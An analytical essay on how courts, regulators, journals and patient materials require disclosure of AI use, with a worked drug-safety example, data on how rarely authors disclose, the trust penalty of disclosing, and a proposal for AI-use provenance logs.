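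Since 1 December 2025, the Ontario Energy Board, the province's energy regulator, has required parties to disclose any content they generate with AI for a proceeding. They must also confirm that they or their representative have verified that content without the help of generative AI (O'Leary, 2025, *OEB Updates Rules To Address Generative AI In Regulatory Filings*). The statement can go at the start of the document, in a cover letter or in the certificate that accompanies the evidence. Members of the public who send in letters of comment have the same duties, and can make the disclosure by marking a field in the board's online form.

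Ontario's rule does not cover documents that a party created for another purpose, such as emails and board minutes. O'Leary points out that a company may write an internal document knowing that it could well end up in an application, and advises disclosing AI use in such cases. The definition of generative AI exempts programs that "follow pre-determined instructions" for tasks such as document editing or speech-to-text, but a language model that edits a report does not follow such instructions, so a cautious filer would disclose AI editing that goes beyond spelling and grammar.

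Macintosh Zheng lists two other Canadian bodies whose work is closer to patents and securities. The Trademarks Opposition Board has adopted a version of the Federal Court's declaration, and Quebec's Financial Markets Administrative Tribunal introduced its own disclosure requirement in late 2025. Both bodies hear disputes, so their rules don't cover what a company should say about AI in its annual report or what an inventor should say in a patent application.

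The utility regulators also work much like courts. Opposing parties file evidence, question it and argue about it, and a declaration of AI use helps the other side decide what to question. An FDA reviewer has no opposing party to rely on, but can ask the sponsor for more data.

Each approach leaves out something the other covers. Suppose a gas company asks for higher rates based on a machine-learning model's forecast of demand over the next five years. The model calculates the forecast from past consumption and would not usually count as generative AI, so the company could file the forecast in Alberta without a declaration, even if it had to declare a chatbot's description of the results. The forecast would affect customers' bills far more than the description. Other parties could still ask about the method through the commission's information requests, but they would have to know to ask.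 Under the FDA's approach, the company would have to explain the forecast but would not have to disclose the chatbot.

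## How the duties to courts, journals and regulators differ, and why

An author may owe several of these duties for the same work. A drug company's safety study can go to the FDA, then to a medical journal, then into an expert's report for a trial, while patients read a summary. Each audience gets a different account of what AI did.

### One analysis, four readers

Suppose a company sells a drug that can injure the liver and wants the FDA to approve the wording of a new warning. It has the medical records of 60,000 people who took the drug. A language model reads the notes and flags 500 people who may have had a liver injury. Two doctors read those 500 records and confirm 300 cases. They also read 1,000 records chosen at random from the 59,500 the model did not flag, and find two cases it missed. A chatbot then helps the company write up the results. This example is invented, but RAPS's *DIA*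 reports that FDA officials are seeing more submissions that combine AI with real-world evidence, which usually means data from ordinary medical care.

The confirmed cases amount to 1 patient in 200. But the model missed two injuries in 1,000 unflagged records, which suggests it missed about 119 in the whole unflagged group. If so, it found only about 72% of the injuries, and the true rate is about 1 in 140. Two is a small number to extrapolate from, so the model might have found as few as 41% of the injuries or as many as 96%, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 80.

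The FDA's reviewers learn the most about the model. Outside the sample, nobody reads a record that the model does not flag, so the model strongly influences the result. A warning that understates the danger could also lead doctors to skip liver tests. The model risk is therefore probably high, and under the draft guidance the company should describe the model, its data and the test, including the range around the 72%. It should also describe the reference method, which is the standard it judged the model against, and how well that method performs. Here the standard is the doctors' reading, so the FDA would want to know how reliable the doctors were. The company doesn't have to mention the chatbot, because the draft excludes writing that does not affect the reliability of results.

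If the company had used the model only for routine monitoring after approval, it could have completed the seven steps without consulting the FDA first.

The journal's readers learn about both uses of AI. If the journal follows ICMJE, the methods section describes the model in enough detail for someone to repeat the analysis, and the acknowledgements mention the chatbot. Readers would not normally get the training details that the FDA may request. Other journals would put these facts elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, the policy of the British Columbia medical journal BCMJ, calls for a description in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, while at PJOHNS the analysis would also go in the abstract. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* calls for a statement of which elements AI generated and leaves editors and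 reviewers to judge whether the use was appropriate.

According to ICMJE (2026), authors should also tell the journal's editor in the cover letter whether a regulatory body has raised concerns about the conduct of the research. An FDA objection to how the company tested the model would arguably count. ICMJE also now expects at least one academic author to have had access to the primary data when academics work with a company.

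That access matters when an English patient with liver damage sues the company, and the company's expert is a professor who co-wrote the paper. Under the Civil Justice Council's recommendation, the professor would have to declare that AI influenced the substance of the report, with enough detail for the other side to test it. The claimant's lawyers should therefore learn about the model and the cases it missed. The professor would not have to disclose the chatbot that helped with the paper unless it also influenced the report. The council wants this duty added to the 2014 guidance on instructing experts. Until that happens, the professor's general duties to the court apply.

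The company's barrister could use AI to draft a skeleton argument based on the professor's report without telling anyone. The parties may also have used AI to select the relevant documents they exchange before the trial. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council saw no pressing need to make parties disclose this, partly because it knew of no dispute about such use that had required a court to intervene.

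Patients are told the least about AI use. Suppose the journal uses AI to write a summary for them, which reads "About 1 in 200 people had a liver injury." ICMJE makes editors responsible for the summary's accuracy and says they should disclose their own use of AI, but it does not say that this disclosure has to reach patients. Unless a labelling law applies, a patient may never learn that AI wrote the sentence, that AI found the cases, or that it probably missed some.

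### The duties side by side

The FDA column in this table describes the draft guidance, and the expert column describes the October recommendation for England. The journal and patient summary columns follow ICMJE.

| | FDA | Medical journal | English court: expert report | English court: legal argument | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A model produces information that supports a decision on safety, effectiveness or quality | Any AI use in producing the work | AI generated or influenced the substantive content | Nothing | Nothing specific to them |
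| What the author says | The question, the context of use and the risk, then as much about the model as the risk requires | The tool and its purpose, plus the method if AI did analysis | Enough for others to test the evidence | The name of the lawyer responsible | Nothing specified |
| When | Preferably before testing the model, then in the filing or on request | At submission and in the paper | In the report | If the judge asks | Not specified |
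| Who checks | Agency reviewers and inspectors | Editors, reviewers, then readers | The other side, then the judge | The other side, then the judge | The editor |
| What follows a breach | The FDA may find the model's evidence inadequate | Correction, and in some cases a finding of misconduct | Hard questions in cross-examination, and less weight for the evidence | Penalties for false content, not for silence about AI | None stated |
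| Stated reason | It may be hard to see how a model reached its conclusion | Validity, confidentiality, transparency and accountability | The other side and the court must be able to scrutinise the evidence | The lawyer already answers for accuracy | The editor answers for accuracy |

The duties differ most in what triggers them. For the FDA and the English courts, the duty depends on whether AI affected the evidence, so using a chatbot only to help with the writing doesn't trigger it. For journals, it depends on whether the authors used AI at all. The timing of disclosure depends on what the recipient can still change. The FDA wants to hear about a model early because the agency can suggest a better test, while a judge can only decide how much weight to give the finished report.

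In the first four columns, the author owes the information to someone who can use it. An FDA reviewer can ask for more data, an editor can send a paper back, a claimant's lawyer can question the professor, and a judge can ask how a lawyer found a case, but patients can't do any of these things.

### Do reliance and responsibility explain the differences?

Duties to disclose AI use may be heavier where readers must rely on content they cannot check, and lighter where a named professional is responsible for the document.

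Much of the difference comes from how far readers must rely on things they can't check. The English recommendations would require a declaration about AI use for evidence from a witness's memory, but not for legal argument, which a judge can check. An FDA reviewer can't tell from a table of results how many liver injuries an AI model missed.

Responsibility explains less about why the duties differ. The professor signs a statement of truth in their own name, and experts often answer to a professional body as well, but the professor still owes a detailed declaration. The company must also document the model even though it remains legally responsible for its drug, and authors must disclose their AI use even though they take responsibility for their papers.

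The duties differ according to whether an error would come to light without disclosure. If a barrister cites an invented case, the other side will probably fail to find it, and the court will know whom to hold responsible. If a model misses 119 liver injuries, nobody looking at the 300 confirmed cases will notice. Because the professor signed, the court can hold someone responsible, but the signature doesn't help anyone find the missing cases. A better hypothesis is that a professional's responsibility can replace disclosure only where the reader can also check the content.

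Some rules still don't fit:

- **Patient summaries.** Patients can't check the analysis and may decide whether to take the drug on the strength of one sentence, but nobody has to tell them about the AI.
- **American and Canadian briefs.** The Northern District of Texas, Judge Arteaga and Canada's Federal Court all require lawyers to disclose AI use in documents whose citations anyone can look up.
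- **Interim witness statements.** The Civil Justice Council's first proposals required only a lawyer's name on witness statements not meant for trial. A judge deciding on an urgent order may rely on such a statement as heavily as a trial judge would.
- **Letters from the public.** The Ontario Energy Board requires disclosure from people who send in comments, although it presumably relies on a letter of comment far less than on a company's evidence.

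The disclosure rules for briefs make some sense if the effort of checking matters, and not only whether checking is possible. An opponent can look up forty citations, but disclosure could help them decide where to start. The rule on letters of comment probably has more to do with the convenience of treating every document alike.

Reliance and responsibility do not fully explain the patients' case. Courts, journals and regulators can refuse a document, so they can set conditions for accepting it. Patients have no such power, so they depend on someone else to write a rule for them.

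### When a reader is entitled to know

A reader needs a more specific reason than curiosity to have a right to know whether an author used AI, and that reason differs from one reader to another.

The strongest reason to require disclosure is that the author asks readers to act on something they can't verify. The FDA relies on this reason, which covers the model that screened the records but not the chatbot. The claimant in the trial has another reason, the right to challenge evidence that could decide the case. That right justifies more detail than the judge alone might need, because the claimant's expert may want to rerun the analysis.

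Assigning credit gives journals a reason to require disclosure that courts and the FDA mostly lack, and that reason applies even if every sentence is accurate. Policies that ask about AI editing as well as analysis make more sense for assigning credit than for catching errors.

Patients are entitled to information because they bear the consequences, and they most need to know how uncertain the result is. "Doctors confirmed liver injuries in 1 in 200 people, but the true figure could be as high as 1 in 80" would help a patient more than a label saying that AI wrote the summary. An editor who checks only that the summary matches the paper's headline figure could miss that it leaves out the uncertainty.

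### Three positions

Supporters of uniform disclosure would give every reader the same full statement. EASE's *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from an association of science editors, comes close to this for journals. It strongly recommends that authors declare all information about AI use in a manuscript, in the relevant sections, in a separate section or through a standard label of facts about the publication. It also recommends that journals monitor compliance with their AI policies and report on it regularly.

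The best argument for extending this to courts and regulators is that authors have a stake in which uses are judged to matter. A company that can leave out "drafting" may classify too much as drafting. A single statement removes that choice and lets readers compare documents. Regular reports would also be easier to compile if everyone declared the same things. But most of the statement would be useless to most readers. FDA reviewers would read about copy-editing, and journal subscribers would get pages on training data. A company might also refuse to publish technical details that it would give the FDA in confidence.

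Matching disclosure to the audience is closer to the current rules. Information helps only readers who can act on it, and the amount disclosed should depend on the harm an error could cause. The FDA, for example, asks for less information about low-risk models, and Legal Futures quotes the Civil Justice Council as wanting an English practice direction to take a "functional, risk-based approach". The drawback is that someone has to decide what each reader needs. Courts and regulators can decide for themselves, but patients can't, and authors asked different questions about one study may give inconsistent answers.

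The last position is that AI needs no separate disclosure rule where a person is accountable. The reasoning is that existing duties already cover every tool, including future ones, and that naming a tool may let its user shift the blame. The council holds this view about lawyers. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's speech to experts seems to support it, since she told them that AI had not changed their duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and competence. She still urged them to declare AI use, which makes sense if they already owe the court transparency.

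Matched disclosure is the best of the three approaches for evidence and analysis, because holding someone accountable doesn't reveal the missed liver injuries, and a uniform statement would make them easy to overlook. For legal argument, and for prose that a reader can trace to its source, having an accountable person is usually enough. Journals can reasonably make an exception for credit. The best argument for uniform disclosure is consistency, but authors can be consistent without sending everyone the same text.

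### When the statements disagree

Suppose different people at the company and the university write the four documents, and these sentences appear in them:

| Document | Sentence | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA filing | "The model found an estimated 72% of liver injuries." | Yes |
| Journal paper | "Two doctors confirmed every case." | Yes, but only every case they counted |
| Expert report | "I did not use AI in preparing this report." | Only of the writing |
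| Patient summary | "Doctors reviewed the records of 60,000 patients." | No, they read 1,500 |

This can happen without anyone lying. The professor typed the report by hand and took the question to be about chatbots. The person who wrote the summary shortened a paragraph. But if the claimant's lawyers get the FDA filing when the parties exchange documents, they can ask why the professor denied using AI in the report when the filing mentions a model. Smith's warning about searching questions would then apply even though the professor had made a declaration. The journal paper could also be affected, because ICMJE treats undisclosed AI use as something that may need correcting.

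Definitions cause some of these contradictions. If a form covers only generative AI, a company that used a different kind of model may answer "no", and a reader may take that to mean the company used no AI. Terms can also differ, so someone who compares a new FDA document that mentions "super intelligence" with an older paper that mentions AI could think the two describe different tools.

The safest method is to write one factual description of the AI use before drafting any of the documents. It should include the tool and version, the dates, the task, what people checked and what they found. The authors can then cut the description to fit each reader, but should not change the facts or figures that remain. For the liver study, the common core might read as follows (the wording is an illustration):

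> A language model screened the records of 60,000 patients for liver injury. Two doctors read the 500 records it flagged and confirmed 300 cases. They also read a random 1,000 of the remaining records and found two more. We estimate that the model found about 72% of all cases (range 41% to 96%).

The FDA filing would also include the model's documentation, and the paper would also mention the chatbot. The professor would add a sentence distinguishing the report from the study, such as "I wrote this report without AI, but the study in section 4 relied on it as described below." Each statement should make clear whether it covers the document or the research behind it, because readers may take an unqualified "no AI" to cover both.

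If the company reruns the analysis with a newer model, the figures will change for a legitimate reason. Later documents should give the date of each analysis and explain the difference, and the authors should consider whether the FDA or the journal needs a correction. An expert should read the earlier statements before signing a new one, because the other side may well have read them.

The FDA filing can omit the chatbot and the paper can omit the training details without contradicting the other documents, as long as neither implies that there was nothing to omit. A useful check before filing is to imagine each reader receiving all four documents at once. The patient summary above would fail this check.

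## Whether authors disclose AI use, and what disclosure costs them

Consistent disclosure statements help readers only if authors make them, and most published counts suggest that few do. Courts and journals can count the disclosures they receive, but they have to estimate how many people should have disclosed AI use.

### Canada's Federal Court

The Federal Court has required declarations of AI use since December 2023. Schmitz reported that by early November 2024 it had received two, one in English and one in French, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. Chief Justice Paul Crampton later put the 2024 total at "three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, according to National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. By May 2025 the total was still only four or five, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes*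 (2025). In October 2025, Crampton called it "disconcerting" that so few lawyers seemed to be disclosing AI use, according to Schmitz's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (2025).

Crampton said that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the audience raise their hands. Some of those lawyers may use AI only for emails or grammar, so we can't tell from this how many filings needed a declaration. But if even one filing in 100 contained AI-generated text, the court should have received about 280 declarations in 2024.

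Crampton saw three possible explanations: people were not using AI to draft submissions, did not know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first is hard to believe. The second must explain some of the lack of disclosure, since Justice Diner's video explaining the notice had only a little over 400 views three days after the court posted it.

Even a lawyer who knew about the notice could misjudge what it covered. Reingold and Burns (2025), in *AI in Canada*, describe *Hussein v Canada* (2025), in which an immigration lawyer used Visto.ai, a research tool made for immigration practitioners. The tool invented two cases and cited a real one for a point that case did not decide. Associate Judge Moore held that the lawyer should have declared the tool. Diner had exempted legal research software in his video, so a lawyer who watched it could have thought no declaration was necessary.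 Moore was much less forgiving of the delay. The lawyer revealed the AI use only after the court had issued four directions, which Moore said amounted to "an attempt to mislead the Court".

### Medical journals

Two groups of medical journals ask every author who submits a paper whether they used AI. The JAMA Network, which publishes 13 journals, has asked since August 2023, and BMJ Group since April 2024. Early in 2026, JAMA published a research letter on the answers each group received.

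Roy Perlis and colleagues found that authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network journals up to October 2025. The share rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over the period. These figures come from *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a MedPage Today report. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), a letter by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals between April and November 2024.

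Authors mostly disclosed minor uses of AI. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, the preprint of the BMJ study, reports that 87% of those who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing and only 2.2% to analyse data. Nearly a third did not name the tool.

In surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers say they have used AI in their research. Comparing those figures with the 5.7% disclosure rate overstates how much AI use goes undisclosed, because the surveys count researchers and the disclosure rate counts papers. A researcher who used AI on one paper out of five would answer yes to the survey and could truthfully answer no to the journals for the other four. Even so, Perlis called AI use "absolutely underreported", and the BMJ researchers also suspected underreporting, either deliberate or because authors were unsure what counted.

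Peer reviewers disclose AI use even less often than authors do. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, an earlier analysis by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found that the highest reviewer disclosure rate at any of the 13 journals was 0.9%. JAMA's guidance advises reviewers not to put manuscripts into AI models, so a reviewer who declares AI use may be admitting to a breach.

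Disclosures are rarer in published papers than in submissions. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that in that quarter, 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

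The 0.1% is probably too low, because He and Bu counted statements only in the methods and acknowledgements. Many journals want the statement in a separate section before the references, and some want it only in the cover letter or the submission system. Studies of single fields found higher but still low rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles, or 2.5%, and *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles in an ophthalmology journal, or 4.4%.

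He and Bu also tested whether journal policies make a difference. About 70% of the 5,114 journals in their sample had a policy on AI, nearly always one requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Of the papers that disclosed AI use, two thirds were in journals with a policy, about what one would expect if the policies had no effect. The comparison is rough, because He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect published papers. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that He and Bu did not establish that the policies caused the rise in disclosure.

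### Why mathematicians disclose more

The share of new mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. Authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research in 6% of the August preprints. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

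De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 preprints posted in two fields during one week in September for statements about AI use. In 53, the authors disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself, and in eight, only for language, typesetting or figures. Six stated that the authors had used no AI, and 85 contained no statement.

Timing explains part of the difference from medicine. The JAMA count ended in October 2025 and the BMJ count a year earlier, and AI has become far more useful to researchers since then. Disclosure has also risen in other sciences. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model.

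The kind of AI use also matters. Of the 61 mathematics preprints that disclosed AI use, 87% had used it for the mathematics, while in the BMJ study 87% of disclosures concerned writing. Authors who used AI to polish some sentences may see nothing worth reporting, but those who omit the source of a proof are claiming an idea that isn't their own. Disclosure probably also harms mathematicians less, because readers can check a proof for themselves, which they can't do with most clinical research.

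Mathematicians have also pressed each other to disclose. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which calls for full disclosure, attracted thousands of signatures. De Bie emailed the authors behind all 152 papers to ask for a statement. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add one when they revised their papers. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should make detailed disclosure compulsory and that researchers should treat it as part of their research. Journal rules cannot explain much of the rise so far, because most of it happened before Springer told the board of De Bie's journal that it would make AI statements obligatory for new submissions by the end of 2026.

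These figures don't show how many mathematicians still hide their AI use, because both AI use and willingness to admit it probably rose in 2026, and a count of disclosure statements can't separate the two. De Bie thinks his figure of about a third underestimates actual use, and some of the authors he wrote to refused to name the model they had used. He recommends that people who used no AI say so as well, because otherwise readers can't tell them from people who used it without saying so.

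### How researchers estimate hidden use

Researchers estimate undisclosed AI use from the words in documents, from detectors, or by asking people anonymously.

The first method compares word frequencies before and after ChatGPT. Suppose a word such as "delve" appears in 1% of sentences that people write and 6% of sentences that a model writes. If it appears in 2% of sentences in this year's papers, the share *a* of AI-written sentences satisfies:

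1% + *a* × (6% − 1%) = 2%

So *a* is 20%. He and Bu used a fuller version called maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the mixture of human and AI text that best fits a large set of documents. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also estimated use across whole groups of papers, 1.1 million in all.

The estimate depends heavily on the two starting rates. If newer models use "delve" in only 3% of sentences, the same 2% implies that AI wrote half the text. If people have picked up the word from chatbots and now use it in 1.5% of their own sentences, the estimate drops to 11%. He and Bu acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a paragraph AI polished from one it invented. It may also mistake the habits of second-language writers for signs of AI.

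Their ratio of 40 to 1 is also only a rough guide to how many authors did not disclose using AI, because it compares an estimated share of AI content with a count of papers. If many authors each used a little AI, the true number could be much higher.

The company unslop (2026), which sells an AI detector, scored 12,750 arXiv papers individually and classed about a third of recent ones as machine-written. To limit false alarms, it set the threshold so that only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, would be flagged. The company says its detector catches 85% of AI academic text, which would put the true share nearer 39%.

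A third is much higher than the 17% implied by He and Bu's ratio, and *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) cites a finding of AI-generated text in nearly 90% of orthopaedic papers. These estimates cover different fields and years, and they also count different things. A paper with a single AI-edited paragraph would add almost nothing to an estimate of the share of AI text, but it could be counted in an estimate of the share of papers that contain any.

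Anonymous surveys can measure AI use and disclosure together, without anyone having to recognise AI text. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* lists a 2023 survey of 416 researchers in which 37% had used AI on manuscripts and 14% reported disclosing it, a much smaller gap than 40 to 1. But people who answer a survey on AI may be unusually interested in it, and some people will not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. Respondents may also count uses that no journal would expect them to disclose.

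Drug applications are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't estimate undisclosed AI use in them. The FDA's count of more than 500 submissions with AI components includes only those the agency knew about.

### The trust penalty

Authors have some reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Typically, some participants learned that a person had used AI for a task, others did not, and everyone rated how much they trusted that person. In every experiment, those who learned of the AI use trusted the person less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer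 who disclosed AI use 20% less.

Softer wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the result, did not prevent the loss of trust. It also made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, which suggests that a universal disclosure rule would not prevent the loss either. Trust fell slightly less among people with a positive view of technology.

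*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up study by Schilke and Reimann, examined why disclosing AI use reduces trust. Participants who learned of the AI use saw the person's way of working as less typical, then the person as less committed to the job, and then the work as less authentic. Together, these judgements accounted for the loss of trust. If this explanation is right, the loss should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because it starts with the belief that using AI is unusual.

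It isn't clear how well these results apply to courts and journals. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) reports that the participants included legal analysts, but people in an experiment were rating strangers, whereas a judge can look up the cited cases. A citation that checks out should repair some of the lost trust. The experiments also do not show how much to disclose. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), a study of news readers, notes that researchers know little about the effect of the level of detail, which varies between courts' disclosure rules.

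There is weak real-world evidence from medicine that disclosing AI use makes rejection more likely. At the JAMA Network journals, authors had disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than in manuscripts that editors accepted or sent back for revision. But authors from countries where English is not an official language also disclosed more often, as did people who submitted letters and opinion pieces, so editors may have turned down these manuscripts for other reasons. A fair test would show editors the same manuscript with and without a disclosure.

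Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals rarely explain how they treat AI disclosures. Authors may fear that a well-written paper will score lower if it discloses AI use, or that a journal will wonder why they didn't use AI if their English is awkward.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. They conclude that disclosure may be the better policy, but whether it is depends on how likely exposure is. For example, if disclosure reduces a reader's trust by 18% and exposure reduces it by twice as much, disclosure preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above one half.

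### When silence pays

The same reasoning applies to fines. An author who thinks only about the consequences will stay silent when:

chance of being found out × sanction < cost of disclosing

In *Hussein*, Canada's Federal Court made its first personal costs order for undisclosed AI use, for $100. If a one-sentence declaration takes five minutes of a lawyer's time, worth $25, a $100 sanction makes disclosure worthwhile only if the chance of being found out is above 25%.

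The actual chance of being caught is probably much lower. If 5% of the 28,000 filings in 2024 had contained undeclared AI text and the court had caught ten of those 1,400, the chance would have been about 0.7% and the expected sanction about 70 cents. The 5% and the ten are guesses, but the expected sanction would still be under $25 if the court had caught 300.

For many lawyers, the five minutes will be the smallest drawback of disclosure. Suppose a lawyer thinks a declaration would lower the chance of winning a $10,000 claim by five percentage points. Disclosure would then cost the client $500 on average. The table shows how high the chance of being caught must be before disclosure becomes the cheaper choice. The largest sanction is the $17,550 that another Canadian lawyer had to pay personally over fake citations.

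| Sanction | Disclosure costs $25 | Disclosure costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | Silence is always cheaper |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 50% |
| $17,550 | 0.14% | 2.8% |

If the chance of discovery is 0.7%, only the largest sanction is enough, and only for lawyers who think disclosure costs them almost nothing.

The chance that a court detects undisclosed AI use varies from one author to another. In *Hussein*, the court discovered it because it could not find the cases cited. A lawyer who checks every citation and rewrites clumsy sentences leaves nothing for the court to notice, so the expected sanction is close to zero however large the fine. The threat of a fine therefore mainly deters carelessness, which courts already punish without a disclosure rule.

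The formula leaves out authors who disclose because the rule requires it or because they would be ashamed not to. Without them, the number of disclosures would probably be zero. The formula also assumes that authors know the rule and recognise that it covers what they did. In a reply reposted as *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, the JAMA researchers suggest that the low rates partly reflect different views of what authors need to disclose.

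Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, is less charitable than He and Bu, who described authors as cautious. Glynn compares undisclosed AI use to a hidden conflict of interest. "I would describe it as a lie," he told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. That is fair for an author who answers no on a disclosure form after a chatbot has drafted the discussion section, but harsh for one who used AI to fix some grammar under a policy that exempts "light editing". Glynn wants publishers to drop that exemption because nobody can tell where light editing ends.

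### Remedies

The Federal Court's main concession to authors is its promise, made in May 2024, that a declaration of AI use will not in itself lead to an adverse inference. Six months later, the court had received two declarations. The promise may have failed to encourage disclosure because few people had heard of it, but it also covers only part of what lawyers fear. It binds the judge, but an opponent can still use the declaration as a reason to attack. The Canadian Bar Association had anticipated the problem. According to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*, the association's concerns about a 2023 draft included how the court would scrutinise and treat a party's submissions.

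Judges may not be able to fully keep a promise not to penalise disclosure, if disclosure lowers their trust without their noticing. The promise is still worth making, because it has no downside and may reassure people without lawyers, who have no other way to know how a court will react. Macintosh Zheng argues that a party who is truthful about AI "should never be worse off than one who stays quiet". The Federal Court's rule does not meet that standard, because nearly everyone who stays quiet currently goes unnoticed.

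Journals could do more than promise not to penalize authors for disclosing AI use. An editor could withhold a statement about language editing from reviewers until they had scored the paper, though reviewers would still need to know about AI used in the analysis. A court can't withhold a declaration this way, because it is meant for the opposing party. Journals could also publish their acceptance rates for papers with and without a declaration, adjusted for the type of article and the authors' country. This would give authors and editors evidence of whether disclosure is penalized.

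A chance to correct the record helps authors who regret leaving something out. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board tells parties to correct an error as soon as they discover it. De Bie's emails suggest that a polite reminder can work the same way, at least for people who are free to revise a preprint. The opportunity should end once someone else raises the problem, because otherwise the best strategy would be to keep quiet and confess only if asked. In *Hussein*, the lawyer could have explained the AI use after the first direction, and the judge objected that the lawyer waited until after the fourth.

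Heavier sanctions are the remedy the Federal Court has threatened most openly. Under its June 2025 guidelines, failing to declare AI use may lead to a costs award or an order to show why the person should not be held in contempt, and Crampton said the court "won't hesitate" to use either. Bigger fines should make lawyers more careful with citations, but they will do little for disclosure unless undeclared use also becomes more likely to be detected, whether through random audits or better evidence of how authors produced their documents. They could even discourage disclosure, because a lawyer who has already filed one document without declaring AI use has more to lose by starting to declare.

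Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with AI detectors could motivate people to comply. Detectors would make undisclosed AI use more likely to be discovered, but they could also falsely flag honest authors, and a court would need better proof than a detector's score before punishing anyone.

Probably the most promising change is to require every author to state whether they used AI, even when the answer is no. An author who leaves out a declaration can claim not to have known about the rule, but falsely ticking "no" is a lie, and many people who would leave out a declaration will not lie. A compulsory answer also means that having a statement no longer sets an author apart, although what it reveals still might. The medical journals already ask everyone and still get few disclosures, so asking is not enough by itself. Perlis thinks it is useful anyway, because it makes authors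 consider, at least briefly, that they remain responsible for the whole article.

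## Keeping a log of AI use and showing each reader only its part

A compulsory question about AI use helps only if the author knows the answer, and people quickly forget what a chatbot contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each one, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they asked the participants where each idea and sentence had come from.

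Mixed work confused people most. When the chatbot supplied an idea and the person wrote the sentence about it, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than when the person did both. Someone who would otherwise be right 19 times in 20 would then be right about half the time. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered, so an author's confidence is a poor guide to how accurate their memory is.

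A provenance log records which people and tools did what, and when, while a document is being made. Courts have begun to notice when there isn't one. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a US district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to select her reading were part of the basis for the expert's opinions. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires experts to disclose that basis, but nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

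### What to record

Suppose a consulting engineer studies why a gas company's pipes leak, and uses a language model to sort 2,600 repair reports by cause. The log entry for that step might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who and when | The engineer, 3 August 2026, 10:40 |
| Tool and version | Claude Opus 4.8, company account |
| Input | The 2,600 reports, and the instruction "Sort these by cause of leak: corrosion, digging, faulty joint, other" |
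| Output | A table of 2,600 rows, saved as it arrived |
| What the person changed | Moved four reports from "other" to "corrosion" |
| What the person checked, and against what | Re-sorted 150 random reports by hand from the original repair forms. Four differed, and the engineer corrected them. |

The engineer should save the output before correcting anything, because otherwise nobody can later separate the model's work from the person's. The last row is the easiest to skip, but a verification certificate depends on it. An entry that only says "Checked" is too vague, whereas a lawyer could certify a citation based on "Read the judgment on CanLII, and it supports paragraph 14".

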